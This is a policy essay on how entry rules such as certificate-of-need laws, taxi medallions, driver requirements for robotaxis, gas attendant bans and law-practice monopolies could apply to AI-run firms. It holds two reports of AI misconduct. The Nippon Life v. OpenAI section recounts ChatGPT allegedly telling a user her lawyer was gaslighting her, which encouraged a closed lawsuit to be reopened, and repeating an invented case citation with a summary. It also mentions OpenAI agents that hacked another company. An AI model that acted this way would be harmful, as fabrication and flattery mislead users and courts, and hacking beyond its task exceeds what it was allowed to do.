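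Repealing a certificate-of-need law can draw more new providers into some kinds of care than others. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *CON Quarterly* summarizes research on a state where the number of home health agencies doubled in the decade after repeal, while the number of surgery centers grew only as fast as the population. A home health agency needs little more than an office and staff, so the permit may have been the main obstacle to opening one.

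The best argument for the laws is that they protect cross-subsidies within hospitals. Hospitals lose money on uninsured patients and on services such as emergency care, and recover it from profitable work such as scheduled surgery. A new surgery center could take the profitable patients and leave the hospital with the losses. *Certificate of need laws*, a systematic review from 2020, lists preventing this "cream-skimming" among the laws' original aims, along with concentrating some operations in hospitals that perform enough of them to do them well. John Lewin, an adviser to Hawaii's governor, made the cross-subsidy argument in 2026 against an exemption for surgery centers, telling legislators that the state's nonprofit hospitals depend heavily on surgical revenue.

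States also use certificates to make hospitals serve poor patients. When an Illinois hospital wanted to close, the state required it to keep some services open in the surrounding low-income community, according to Pitsor and Parham of the National Conference of State Legislatures. Delaware, North Carolina and Virginia require financial help for patients who can't pay.

Lewin's testimony explains how repeal could hurt hospitals but does not measure how many services close afterward. Tennessee will test another approach. Its new hospital license will require charity care and treatment of Medicaid patients without limiting the number of hospitals. This keeps the obligation but removes some of the protection that helped pay for it. Joey Hensley, a state senator from a rural district, doubts that repeal will bring in new hospitals, because he does not think the law kept them away.

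### Certificates in the hands of an AI-run hospital

North Carolina issues each certificate to a named person for a specific place and project, and the statute counts a corporation as a person. If HCA had handed Mission's management to AI in 2023, it could still have pursued the same appeals. AdventHealth would have waited just as long even if it had promised to keep people in charge of every decision.

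The statute defines a hospital as an institution that treats inpatients "by or under supervision of physicians," and an applicant must show that "health manpower and management personnel" are available. But it sets no minimum amount of supervision or number of staff, so in the earlier invented example, m, the human minutes that the law requires per case, would have no value. Where nurses are scarce, the staffing test could even favor an AI-run applicant, which would need to find fewer of them. The requirement to propose the cheapest or most effective alternative could also favor an AI-run applicant.

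A hospital must also keep the promises in its application. AdventHealth's certificate limits it to 67 acute care beds, 12 emergency exam rooms and three portable ultrasound machines. It has no separate condition on staffing, but it requires the company to comply with everything material in its application. If a hospital had promised a certain number of nurses in its application, officials could object when software replaced them. This is the statute's most promising tool for protecting human work, but it is weak because it depends on what the applicant chose to promise. Also, when officials judge whether a hospital has departed from its plans, the statute directs them to consider cost increases, and automation would usually reduce costs.

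The coverage list leaves several routes open to an AI-run firm:

| What the firm wants to do in North Carolina | Does it need a certificate? |
|---|---|
| Build a hospital or add beds | Yes |
| Buy an MRI scanner | Since November 21, 2026, generally only in counties with 125,000 people or fewer |
| Buy an existing hospital | No, if it gives written notice |
| Install data processing equipment | No, if it gives written notice |
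| Diagnose patients online without its own medical equipment | Usually not |

The exemption for data processing equipment has no price limit. An incumbent could spend $50 million on computers to automate its administration without a review of need, although it might need a certificate to add a single bed. The statute does not define "data processing equipment", so officials might dispute whether it covers a system that also treats patients. The exemption for buying an existing hospital lets an AI-run company acquire an incumbent's position instead of competing with it. HCA entered Asheville in 2019 by paying $1.5 billion for Mission's nonprofit parent system, which it turned into a for-profit business.

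Online diagnosis could require a certificate, because the list also covers capital spending of more than $4 million, adjusted for inflation, to develop a health service, and the statute defines health services to include diagnosis. A software company that built its own expensive facilities for North Carolina patients might therefore need a certificate. If it bought pay-as-you-go computing from a cloud provider instead, it would probably record an operating expense, which doesn't count. The statute also regulates "diagnostic centers," but only if their medical diagnostic equipment costs more than $3 million. A service that patients reach on their own phones might own no such equipment. It would still have to obey medical licensing law, but a local hospital could not use the certificate procedure to keep it out.

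Some states' laws also cover particular services. In 2020, 23 states required certificates specifically for substance use treatment (Bailey, Lu and Vogt 2022, *Certificate-of-need laws and substance use treatment*). The Institute for Justice (2020) also found that the requirements are not limited to facilities with large capital investments. Legislators could add online care to the services covered, but a need test would then limit human-run online clinics as well.

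Software may also revive cream-skimming in states that keep their certificate-of-need laws. An online service could take consultations that help pay for a hospital's emergency department, without having one of its own to support. Surgical revenue is safer because an operation still needs an operating room, and North Carolina regulates most operating rooms in the state.

A state that wanted certificates to protect human-run hospitals could add a condition that people must decide admissions or treatment, as some states add conditions on charity care. It would have to apply the condition to existing hospitals too, or they could automate while new hospitals could not. Recent attempts to regulate hospital ownership suggest that this would be difficult. In 2026 Maine's Senate rejected a bill to require certificates for sales involving private equity investors, after the state's hospital association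 raised concerns. Maryland's hospital association opposed a similar bill on mergers, saying it would burden routine transactions such as leasing office space. Hospitals would probably oppose a human-decision condition for the same reason, because it would restrict them as well as their rivals.

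## Taxi permits, ride-hailing apps and driverless cars

Taxi permits restrict entry much as certificates of need do, but taxi owners have faced a well-funded technology company that entered their market without the permit. Hospitals have so far mostly avoided this kind of competitor.

### How a cap made a permit worth $1 million

New York City has limited the number of its taxis since 1937, and from the late 1940s until 1996 it allowed only 11,787. Every yellow cab needs a permit called a medallion, after the metal plate on the car's hood, and the permit's owner can sell it. For decades only these cabs could legally pick up people who hailed them on the street. An owner could drive the cab or lease the medallion to other drivers by the shift.

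The price of a medallion depends on the extra profit it brings. Suppose that this profit is π a year, after the costs of the car and the driver's time. If buyers want a yearly return of r and expect the profit to grow at a rate of g, a medallion is worth about

P = π / (r − g).

In an invented example, a profit of $50,000, a required return of 7% and expected growth of 2% give a permit price of $1 million. If buyers start to expect 4% growth, the price rises to almost $1.7 million, even though cabs earn no more than before.

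Real prices also rose faster than earnings. A New York Times investigation by Rosenthal found that medallion prices rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, though drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders wrote risky loans and encouraged owners to refinance, and some industry leaders overpaid for medallions to push up the price. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *June 2013 Medallion Sales Chart* shows most full-price sales of individual medallions at between $1.015 million and $1.1 million. The commission's *June 2014 Medallion Sales Chart* shows ordinary individual medallions still selling for $970,000 to $1.05 million, and companies paying up to $2.4 million for a pair.

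The economist Gordon Tullock used taxi medallions in 1975 to illustrate what he called the transitional gains trap. The first owners get a valuable permit cheaply. Later buyers pay its full value, so they earn only an ordinary return. They still have to defend the cap on permits, because they would lose a large sum if the city lifted it.

### Entry first, legalization later

Uber could enter New York in 2011 without the city abolishing medallions because city law already allowed black cars, a class of chauffeured vehicle, to carry passengers who arranged their rides in advance. The law did not cap the number of black cars, and Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, describes how Uber registered tens of thousands of vehicles through this system. A legal dispute followed over whether requesting a ride by app counted as arranging it in advance or as hailing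 a cab. Lenders with money in medallions sued the city, and in 2015 a Queens judge dismissed the case, writing that nobody could reasonably have expected a medallion to be "a shield against the rapid technological advances of the modern world." The next year, a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by Chicago's taxi companies, holding that a medallion gave its owner a right to operate a taxi but no right to be free from competition.

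Elsewhere, Uber argued more boldly that it was a technology company and so did not have to follow taxi law at all. California regulators ordered it to stop operating in 2010. Three years later they created a new legal category, the transportation network company, for businesses that connect passengers with people driving their own cars.

By the time cities tried to limit ride-hailing, many of their residents depended on it. When New York considered a cap in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio Mode", named after the mayor, to its app to warn riders that they would wait 25 minutes for a car if it passed. The City Council dropped the measure, and the number of Ubers grew to more than 80,000.

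Ride-hailing companies that lost in a city could turn to the state legislature. Austin's voters upheld fingerprint checks for drivers in 2016, and Uber and its main rival, Lyft, left. A year later Texas passed a law overriding the city's rule, and both companies returned. By 2018 most American states had passed laws limiting what cities could require of ride-hailing companies. The companies no longer had to contest the same rules in every city, and state legislators were less beholden to local taxi owners than city officials were.

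New York stopped issuing most new licenses for app-based cars in August 2018. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Van Hailin'* (2025) counts 82,225 vehicles working for the largest ride-hailing companies and 14,244 taxis. The city imposed the cap only after app-based cars outnumbered taxis by more than five to one, so it now protects Uber and Lyft from any later entrant that needs its own fleet.

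The city also set a minimum rate of pay for app drivers. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026), the companies also avoided this rule by locking drivers out of the apps, which cost some drivers nearly half their income. The commission had to add protections against lockouts when it raised the pay standard in June 2025.

### What medallion owners and drivers lost

By August 2014, the price of an individual New York taxi medallion had started to fall and was between $875,000 and $1 million (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, *August 2014 Medallion Sales Chart*). One sold for $241,000 in March 2017 (CBS News, *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?*). The average price reached its lowest point, $79,106, in May 2021, when the pandemic had also emptied the streets (Daus, *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*). In October 2025 the price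 was $115,000 (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*). Philadelphia's medallions sold for even less, at $15,000 (Philadelphia Parking Authority, *Applications Completed in September 2025*).

Monthly taxi rides in New York fell by about half, from 13 million in January 2013 to 6.7 million in January 2019, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2025). But Rosenthal's findings suggest that ride-hailing was only part of the reason permit prices fell. Lost customers explain the lower profit, while the end of the lending boom would help explain why buyers stopped expecting profit to grow. If the extra profit in the invented example halves to $25,000 and buyers stop expecting it to grow, the formula gives a price of about $357,000, a fall of 64%.

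*Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), the best study of drivers' earnings, found a much smaller loss. It compared American cities that Uber entered at different times. After Uber arrived, hourly earnings fell by about 10% for taxi drivers on company payrolls, relative to those in cities it had not yet entered, and the number of taxi drivers did not fall. The comparison covers only Uber's early years and leaves out owners' losses on their medallions. Still, the 10% fall in pay, compared with a fall of more than 90% in the price of a medallion, suggests that the cap had mostly protected medallion owners.

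Drivers who owned their permits were hit hardest, especially those who had bought near the peak with borrowed money. Khalifeh's *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (2026) reports that at least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018. The city later arranged more than $471 million in debt relief and cut some owners' monthly payments from as much as $5,000 to $1,234, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Addressing financial burdens on medallion owners* (2025). The average yellow cab driver now takes home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before taxes.

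### Where governments expelled Uber

Denmark passed a law in 2017 requiring fare meters and seat sensors in every car that carried paying passengers, and Uber left. Danish courts had already convicted some of its drivers of running illegal taxis. In 2016, after taxi drivers blockaded central Budapest, Hungary let its communications authority block unlicensed ride-hailing apps, and Uber left there too. Uber suspended its service in Barcelona in 2019 when the Catalan government required passengers to book at least 15 minutes ahead.

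These governments made it hard for Uber to operate while it sought public support. A driver who faces a personal fine may quit even if the company is willing to pay to fight the case, and the company can't message users through a blocked app. Catalonia's waiting period kept the service legal but removed most of its convenience. Politicians also had a reason to act quickly, because taxi drivers could block a city center.

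Uber eventually returned to all three places by working with licensed taxis. The drivers kept their licensed work, but a software company now sent some of them their customers. The license had protected driving but left dispatching open to competition. The same could happen to any profession that relies on a license while software takes over the rest of its business.

### Laws that require a driver

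Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities by June 2026, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). New York was not one of them. State law requires a human driver to keep a hand on the steering wheel, and the city's taxi commission does not allow driverless cars to carry paying passengers, as *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) explains. Waymo's city permit to test its cars with a person behind the wheel expired in March.

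In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities outside New York City, such as Buffalo and Albany, opt into trials of driverless cars. She withdrew the plan in February, before legislators formally considered it. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes the opposition as an unusual alliance of labor unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber backs. Waymo has since funded a campaign group whose advisers include a former City Council speaker and a former state motor vehicles commissioner. In September no company had approval to run a driverless service in New York State.

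Uber once told New Yorkers that limits on new technology would leave them waiting for a ride, but it now gains from limits on its competitors. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributes Uber's alliance with labor to its rivalry with Waymo. Uber's interests are mixed, since it began offering Waymo rides through its own app in Austin in 2025. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports that Uber spent $10.3 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, while Waymo spent $1.1 million. Most of Uber's money went to a campaign to change car insurance law, so these figures do not show how much it spent opposing driverless cars.

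After meeting with labor leaders, Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey's administration dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride-hailing, according to Boston Globe reporting relayed in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). The App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 ride-hailing drivers, was at the meeting. In 2025, Boston councilors had proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. In neighboring Cambridge, drivers' unions were still rallying against Waymo and testifying to a council committee in October 2026, according to *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026). The people defending human drivers in Massachusetts are largely ride-hailing drivers, whose arrival hurt the taxi trade a decade earlier.

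The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every robotaxi, and the original proposal would have required paying monitors at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of ride-hailing jobs as well as passengers. Mayor Jacob Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban and vetoed it. In October, an attempt to override the veto won seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

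Frey's description is fair in terms of cost. A monitor who sits in the car for the whole trip spends as much time on it as a driver would, so the robotaxi company would save on labor only if monitors earned less than drivers. The ordinance would have protected jobs very well but done little for human control, since the monitor would have nothing to decide on an ordinary trip.

California's legislature tried the same approach with trucks. In 2023 it passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained human operator in every autonomous truck over 10,000 pounds. The state senate approved it by 36 votes to 2, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing law gave the state's motor vehicle department enough authority over safety. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The vetoes left the decision to the department, which could allow the trucks without a vote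 of the legislature. It did not allow autonomous trucks of that weight at the time, but in 2025 it proposed rules that would.

Shepherd (2026) reports in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* that Illinois lawmakers were still weighing a pilot program for driverless cars in November 2026, while Waymo mapped Chicago's streets and ride-hailing drivers warned of job losses. In Washington, D.C., a revised bill would allow driverless cars but limit each company to 200 and give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. Regulators could also set how many cars each remote operator may oversee, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). If each operator oversaw ten cars, an hour of driving would require six minutes of human time, so under this rule alone a robotaxi company would keep most of its savings on labor. The fleet cap would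 protect human drivers better, because a company with 200 cars can't take over a city's taxi trade.

In most of these disputes, the side that needed a new law lost. Waymo has not obtained the laws it needs in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois, and vetoes stopped the ones unions needed in California and Minneapolis. An old traffic law that assumes a human driver may therefore protect drivers better than a new law written to protect them, because defenders of the old law only have to block a bill. Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles in 2017, before there was much of a fight and when few drivers had reason to worry about their jobs.

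Tesla may have found a way around New York's law without new legislation. In 2026 it began driving its Cybercabs around the city with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. City officials classify the system as driver assistance because the person must pay attention and be ready to take over. Tesla therefore does not need the permit that Waymo had to get. Waymo had submitted ten reports and met city officials more than 20 times. Bruce Schaller, an analyst who studied Uber's growth in New York, speculated to Khalifeh that Tesla may be "trying to build a constituency for the service." But Tesla does not yet carry paying passengers there, so it has no riders to mobilize.

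### Gasoline attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey has prohibited drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949. The official reason was fire safety, but the law also benefited established stations. Irving Reingold had opened a large self-service station in Hackensack and undercut his neighbors by about three cents a gallon. He later said rival dealers had lobbied for the ban to stop him. Self-service spread across the rest of the country in the 1970s without the fires the law was meant to prevent, but New Jersey kept its ban.

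Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951, loosened it in stages, and repealed it in August 2023. The state first allowed self-service in rural counties at night, then at all hours, and it suspended the ban elsewhere during the pandemic and in heat waves. Stations in the more populous counties must still provide an attendant for at least half of their pumps, which preserves some of the jobs, and they must charge the same price at attended and self-service pumps.

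Station owners in both states complained that they could not find enough workers. Owners in New Jersey backed a 2022 bill that would have let drivers choose self-service, but legislative leaders opposed it and it failed. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year, 73% of New Jersey residents said they preferred to have someone pump their gas. Many Oregonians, by contrast, had already used self-service pumps under the exceptions by the time their legislature voted.

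Gas station attendants cost customers little. The economist Vitor Melo estimated that letting rural Oregonians pump their own gasoline lowered prices by about four cents a gallon. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would save $20, and some people would willingly pay that to avoid pumping gas in the rain.

### Why some rules lasted

A gas station can't break the attendant rule unnoticed, because its pumps stand beside a public road and any passing inspector can see who is holding the nozzle. It also can't move to another state and keep its customers. A driverless car is almost as easy to spot. An Uber was much harder to tell from a private car, and an inspector often had to order a ride to find out. Visibility also helps these rules politically, because voters can picture the attendant or driver who would lose a job.

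But visibility did not protect the medallion, even though yellow cabs are highly visible. Uber offered more cars and shorter waits, often at lower fares, so its riders had far more to lose from enforcement than New Jersey's motorists do. Driverless cars could offer gains of that size. Nessen (2026) reports in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that Hunter College researchers, after retracting an earlier analysis that had criticized Waymo's safety record, found that its cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles. Critics can still point to a federal investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a California school. If the safety advantage holds up, though, passengers will suffer more injuries and pay more under a law that requires human drivers.

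Uber probably succeeded in New York where Waymo failed mostly because Uber could grow before the rules were enforced. New Yorkers who used the app in 2015 knew what they might lose. Hardly any of them rely on driverless taxis today, so Hochul could withdraw her plan without taking anything away from them. Oregon's temporary exceptions likewise gave people some experience of pumping their own gas, which most New Jersey drivers get only when they leave the state. There are too few cases to separate this cause from the others, but the order of events is similar in each.

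Waymo had little chance to grow before regulators acted, as Uber had, because it needed its own fleet of conspicuous cars, which a city could impound. An AI service that gives advice online is more like Uber in this respect, since it needs no cars and could reach a million users before a regulator had finished classifying it.

Even the rules that lasted protect jobs much better than they protect human control. New Jersey would still require an attendant at a gas station where software set the prices, ordered the fuel and scheduled the shifts. New York requires a human driver in every Uber, but the company's software already chooses the driver for each trip and sets the fare.

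## Legal services: practice monopolies, ownership bans and AI law firms

Two rules protect American lawyers from outside competitors. Every state allows only licensed lawyers to practice law, and almost every state allows only lawyers to own law firms. Both rules would apply to an AI company that opened its own law firm. The company may avoid them by instead offering a chatbot to people who act as their own lawyers, and a federal court in Chicago is considering whether that is lawful.

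### Who may practice law and who may own a law firm

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' association, writes model rules of professional conduct, and each state adopts its own version. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) explains that every state, in line with Model Rule 5.5, restricts legal practice to licensed lawyers. Anyone else who practices law commits the unauthorized practice of law. The ban is meant to protect the public from incompetent advice and preserve the integrity of the legal system.

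Unlicensed people may still provide legal information. A bookshop can sell a guide to divorce, but its owner can't tell a customer which assets to demand. The line between legal information and legal advice is much harder to draw for a chatbot, which can explain a statute in general terms and then apply it to the user's dispute in the next sentence.

Model Rule 5.4 bars lawyers from sharing fees or owning a law firm with nonlawyers. Its defenders worry that investors would put their returns ahead of clients' interests, for example by pressing a lawyer to settle a case early. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* describes a growing consensus among scholars that the rule cuts law firms off from the money and technology that have transformed other industries. A firm that nonlawyers may partly or wholly own is called an alternative business structure (ABS).

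The ownership rule depends on whether a firm's owners are licensed lawyers and has little to do with who does the work. A firm owned by 50 accountants and three lawyers would break the rule in most states, even if the owners made every decision themselves. A lawyer who owned every share of a firm could let software do the research, drafting and settlement strategy without breaking it.

That lawyer's other professional duties would be more of an obstacle. In 2024 the ABA advised lawyers to review AI output carefully before relying on it. But this guidance sets no minimum review time, so m in the earlier invented example would be however many minutes the lawyer could defend as a careful review.

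### How Illinois extended its ban to corporations

For much of the nineteenth century, many states let almost anyone practice law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief because the plaintiff's unlicensed agent had signed it. The court thought the state's Attorney Act protected litigants "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders."

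Later in the century, legal work expanded beyond the courthouse into business transactions and paperwork, and corporations began doing some of it without lawyers. These corporations were much more powerful competitors than the occasional unlicensed agent. In 1917 Illinois passed a second law, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers.

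Concern about incompetence does not fully explain a ban on corporations, because a corporation can hire competent lawyers. Carollo and colleagues found that, across many trades, workers who faced new competition were more likely to get regulation, and the timing of the ban fits that pattern. A single statute can't prove the motive, though, and a legislature might reasonably have feared that a corporation would put its shareholders ahead of its clients.

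The 1917 law would restrict AI developers mainly because they are corporations. It would also stop a corporation staffed entirely by people from selling legal advice, but it would not stop a partnership of lawyers from having software handle its cases.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which bought its employees' disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer stopped paying her benefits in 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled, gave up all further claims over the policy and agreed to a permanent dismissal of the case.

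According to the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in March 2026, Dela Torre told her lawyer a year after the settlement that she wanted to reopen the case. He replied that it could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. By Nippon Life's account, ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case, arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." The day before the ruling, Dela Torre had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to that case. The insurer says she has since filed 44 motions and similar papers in it, all with ChatGPT's help. One of her filings cited a decision, Carr v. Gateway, that does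 not exist at the citation she gave. When the insurer's side asked about the case, ChatGPT gave the same citation and a summary of the ruling.

Nippon Life says it has spent about $300,000 responding. It is asking the court to make OpenAI repay that sum and pay $10 million in punitive damages, and to bar OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

In its complaint, Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of violating the Attorney Act, which bars any "person" from practicing law without a license, "either directly or indirectly." Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly, to include "all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters. Kalish thinks the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law is the obvious fit for a company that allegedly gives legal advice through a chatbot, but Nippon Life did not plead it.

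OpenAI's defense shows why this choice could matter. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill," according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. That argument would have helped less under the 1917 law, because OpenAI is a corporation, but the company could still have argued that supplying a chatbot is not the same as providing a legal service.

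OpenAI's other main argument is that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so. The ban on unauthorized practice does not apply to people who handle their own cases, but Kalish points out that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same advice and drafted the same motions would clearly have broken the law. The court therefore has to decide whether OpenAI is more like the friend or the publisher of a book of legal forms.

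Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT for improving access to justice while denying that it has any legal knowledge. These positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a form book helps people in court without knowing any law. But a form book can't read a letter from a customer's own lawyer and tell her that he is manipulating her, so on the facts Nippon Life alleges, the comparison with the friend seems closer.

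The insurer also accuses OpenAI of interfering with its settlement contract and of helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that these claims require. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI itself had the intent and showed it in how it trained the model. It has also pointed the court to OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which seems inconsistent with a tool that only predicts the next word.

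The court could order OpenAI to pay on either of these claims without deciding whether software can practice law. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, lawyer Eran Kahana argues that the case is really about product liability. He expects these two claims to have a better chance than the licensing claim. As of October 2026, the case was still pending, and the only ruling in Nippon Life's favor on the underlying dispute was the one that kept Dela Torre's first lawsuit closed.

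If Nippon Life wins on the licensing claim, an injunction would bind OpenAI in Illinois, but it would not bind other AI companies or apply in other states. According to the complaint, OpenAI already changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Kahana considers such a prohibition only a disclaimer, because it does not make the software refuse. An injunction might require OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse, which would give lawyers some protection from chatbots.

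Licensing laws are supposed to protect people like Dela Torre from bad advice, but the plaintiff here is her opponent, an insurance company, which is using one to recover what it spent answering her. Large organizations that people sue may be important allies of the legal profession, because they have money for litigation and a strong interest in making lawsuits harder to write.

### Clients who act as their own lawyers

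*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) tracks civil cases in 89 US federal districts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with at least one self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026).

AI seems to be writing a growing share of the complaints that open these cases. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy checked a random sample of 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026 with AI-detection software. Before 2023 it flagged one complaint in 800, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. The rate rose to 1.0% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

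Sources differ on whose complaints these were. Kalish and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* present the figure as a share of self-represented litigants' filings, while The Decoder describes a random sample of federal complaints in general. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined only complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. It estimates that 13.9% of those that did not use a standard form showed AI writing, after adjusting for how many the same method would have flagged before ChatGPT. This estimate is an average over the years since generative AI became widely available, so it is probably lower than a figure for 2026 alone would be.

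Georgetown Law calls detection software a suspect research method and argues that AI does not explain the whole rise in self-representation. False alarms are unlikely to have produced most of the increase in flagged complaints, because the software flagged a very small share of complaints from before 2023. The second objection is stronger. In Vermont, self-represented filings jumped from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, nearly all because of petitions asking courts to make the federal immigration agency act. AI may have made those petitions easier to write, but problems at the agency presumably gave people a reason to file.

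The detector could also miss a lot of AI use. If someone asks ChatGPT whether to sue and then writes the complaint in her own words, AI has done part of a lawyer's job without leaving a trace in the text.

These figures suggest that people are getting around the lawyers' monopoly by representing themselves, but they do not show that lawyers have lost much work. Compared with the 2019 fiscal year, the 89 districts had 62% more self-represented cases in 2025 (roughly 16,000 more) and 3% fewer cases in which everyone had a lawyer (roughly 6,000 fewer). Much of the growth may therefore have come from people who would otherwise not have sued. Some of them also create work for opposing lawyers, as Nippon Life's legal bills show.

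There is also little evidence that AI makes self-represented people as successful as those with lawyers. *The New Pro Se* finds no improvement in win rates, and courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints it flagged as AI-written. These complaints cited more law and came disproportionately from first-time filers. AI might have written them badly, or it might have helped people file weak cases that a lawyer would have turned down, as Dela Torre's lawyer did when he told her the case was closed.

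When a court filing contains legal errors made by AI, courts usually penalize the person who filed it. According to Pierga, a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and a federal court in Michigan fined another litigant $2,900. A client whose lawyer makes the same mistake can at least try to sue the lawyer.

Lawyers also offer confidentiality that a chatbot may not. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents that a criminal defendant had produced with the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude, so prosecutors could read what he had typed. Kahana explains that, under the court's reasoning, privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client fiduciary duties. On the same day, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan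 protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT materials under a separate rule for documents that people prepare for a lawsuit. People who represent themselves may keep some confidentiality, but anyone who fears a criminal investigation has a good reason to talk to a human lawyer.

Corporations, which include some of the legal profession's best customers, also cannot represent themselves in federal court. They must appear through a licensed lawyer, no matter how capable their software is. This rule secures a role for lawyers in business litigation, though the lawyer could still rely on AI for almost everything said in court.

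### Why Arizona's program grew and Utah's shrank

In 2020 Arizona and Utah loosened their rules, hoping to make legal help cheaper for people who couldn't afford it. Arizona's supreme court abolished Rule 5.4 after deciding that it was an economic restriction rather than an ethical one. The state now licenses ABS firms, but people in those firms still need a law license to practice law.

Utah's supreme court went further in one respect by creating a regulatory sandbox, separate from the state's AI office, in which approved businesses could get a waiver of the ownership rule, the ban on unauthorized practice, or both. A business with both waivers could raise money from outside investors and let software give legal advice.

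Arizona had 19 ABS firms in 2022 and 136 by the end of April 2025, according to Stanford Law School. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the state had approved more than 150 applications by April 2026. Utah's sandbox shrank from 39 businesses to 11 over the three years to April 2025.

Utah's numbers fell because its regulators sharply restricted who could take part. They had watched Arizona's ABS firms concentrate on personal injury cases and mass torts, in which thousands of people sue over the same product. Lawyers usually take a percentage of what the client wins, so these cases attract private equity and companies that finance lawsuits. Utah wanted to help people with evictions, debts and divorces, so it strictly limited which clients a sandbox business could serve. Arizona treats ABS firms like any other law firm and lets them work in any area of law.

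Arizona also offers investors more certainty than Utah. An Arizona firm must renew its license every two years, but the state has repealed the rule that once banned such firms. Utah's sandbox expires in 2027, and investors have little reason to fund a business that might lose its permission to operate before it earns a profit.

Arizona supervises these firms. In *Arizona's Alternative Business Structures*, Gallagher explains that each must employ a compliance lawyer and disclose anyone who owns more than 10% or has authority over its decisions. Those people must pass checks on their finances and criminal history, and the firm can face penalties of up to $1 million for misconduct.

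The evidence on how well this works is mixed. A 2025 Stanford report counted only two firms that had faced official disciplinary proceedings. But in February 2026, the Arizona Republic found that 10% of license holders had been accused of mishandling cases, misleading clients or defrauding consumers. Some of those accusations may be false, and the Stanford count would miss any misconduct that regulators ignored.

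Arizona's growth is weak evidence about AI-run organizations. Some of its firms focus on technology. The accounting firm KPMG, for instance, opened a law firm there in 2025 that promised services "powered by artificial intelligence." But much of the money has gone into finding injured people and financing their lawsuits, and firms still need a licensed lawyer to practice law. Utah, unlike Arizona, let software take the lawyer's place, but its sandbox has not attracted the kinds of technology that regulators seem to have wanted. One likely reason is that an AI company can already answer legal questions from people in Utah through a general chatbot, so it gains little by applying to do this under supervision.

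### California shuts out Arizona's firms

An Arizona ABS firm can advertise for clients nationwide, but it needs local lawyers to take their cases to court in other states. Many of these firms pass clients to partners elsewhere and share the fee. The Arizona Republic wrote that they "operate more like call centers than law firms."

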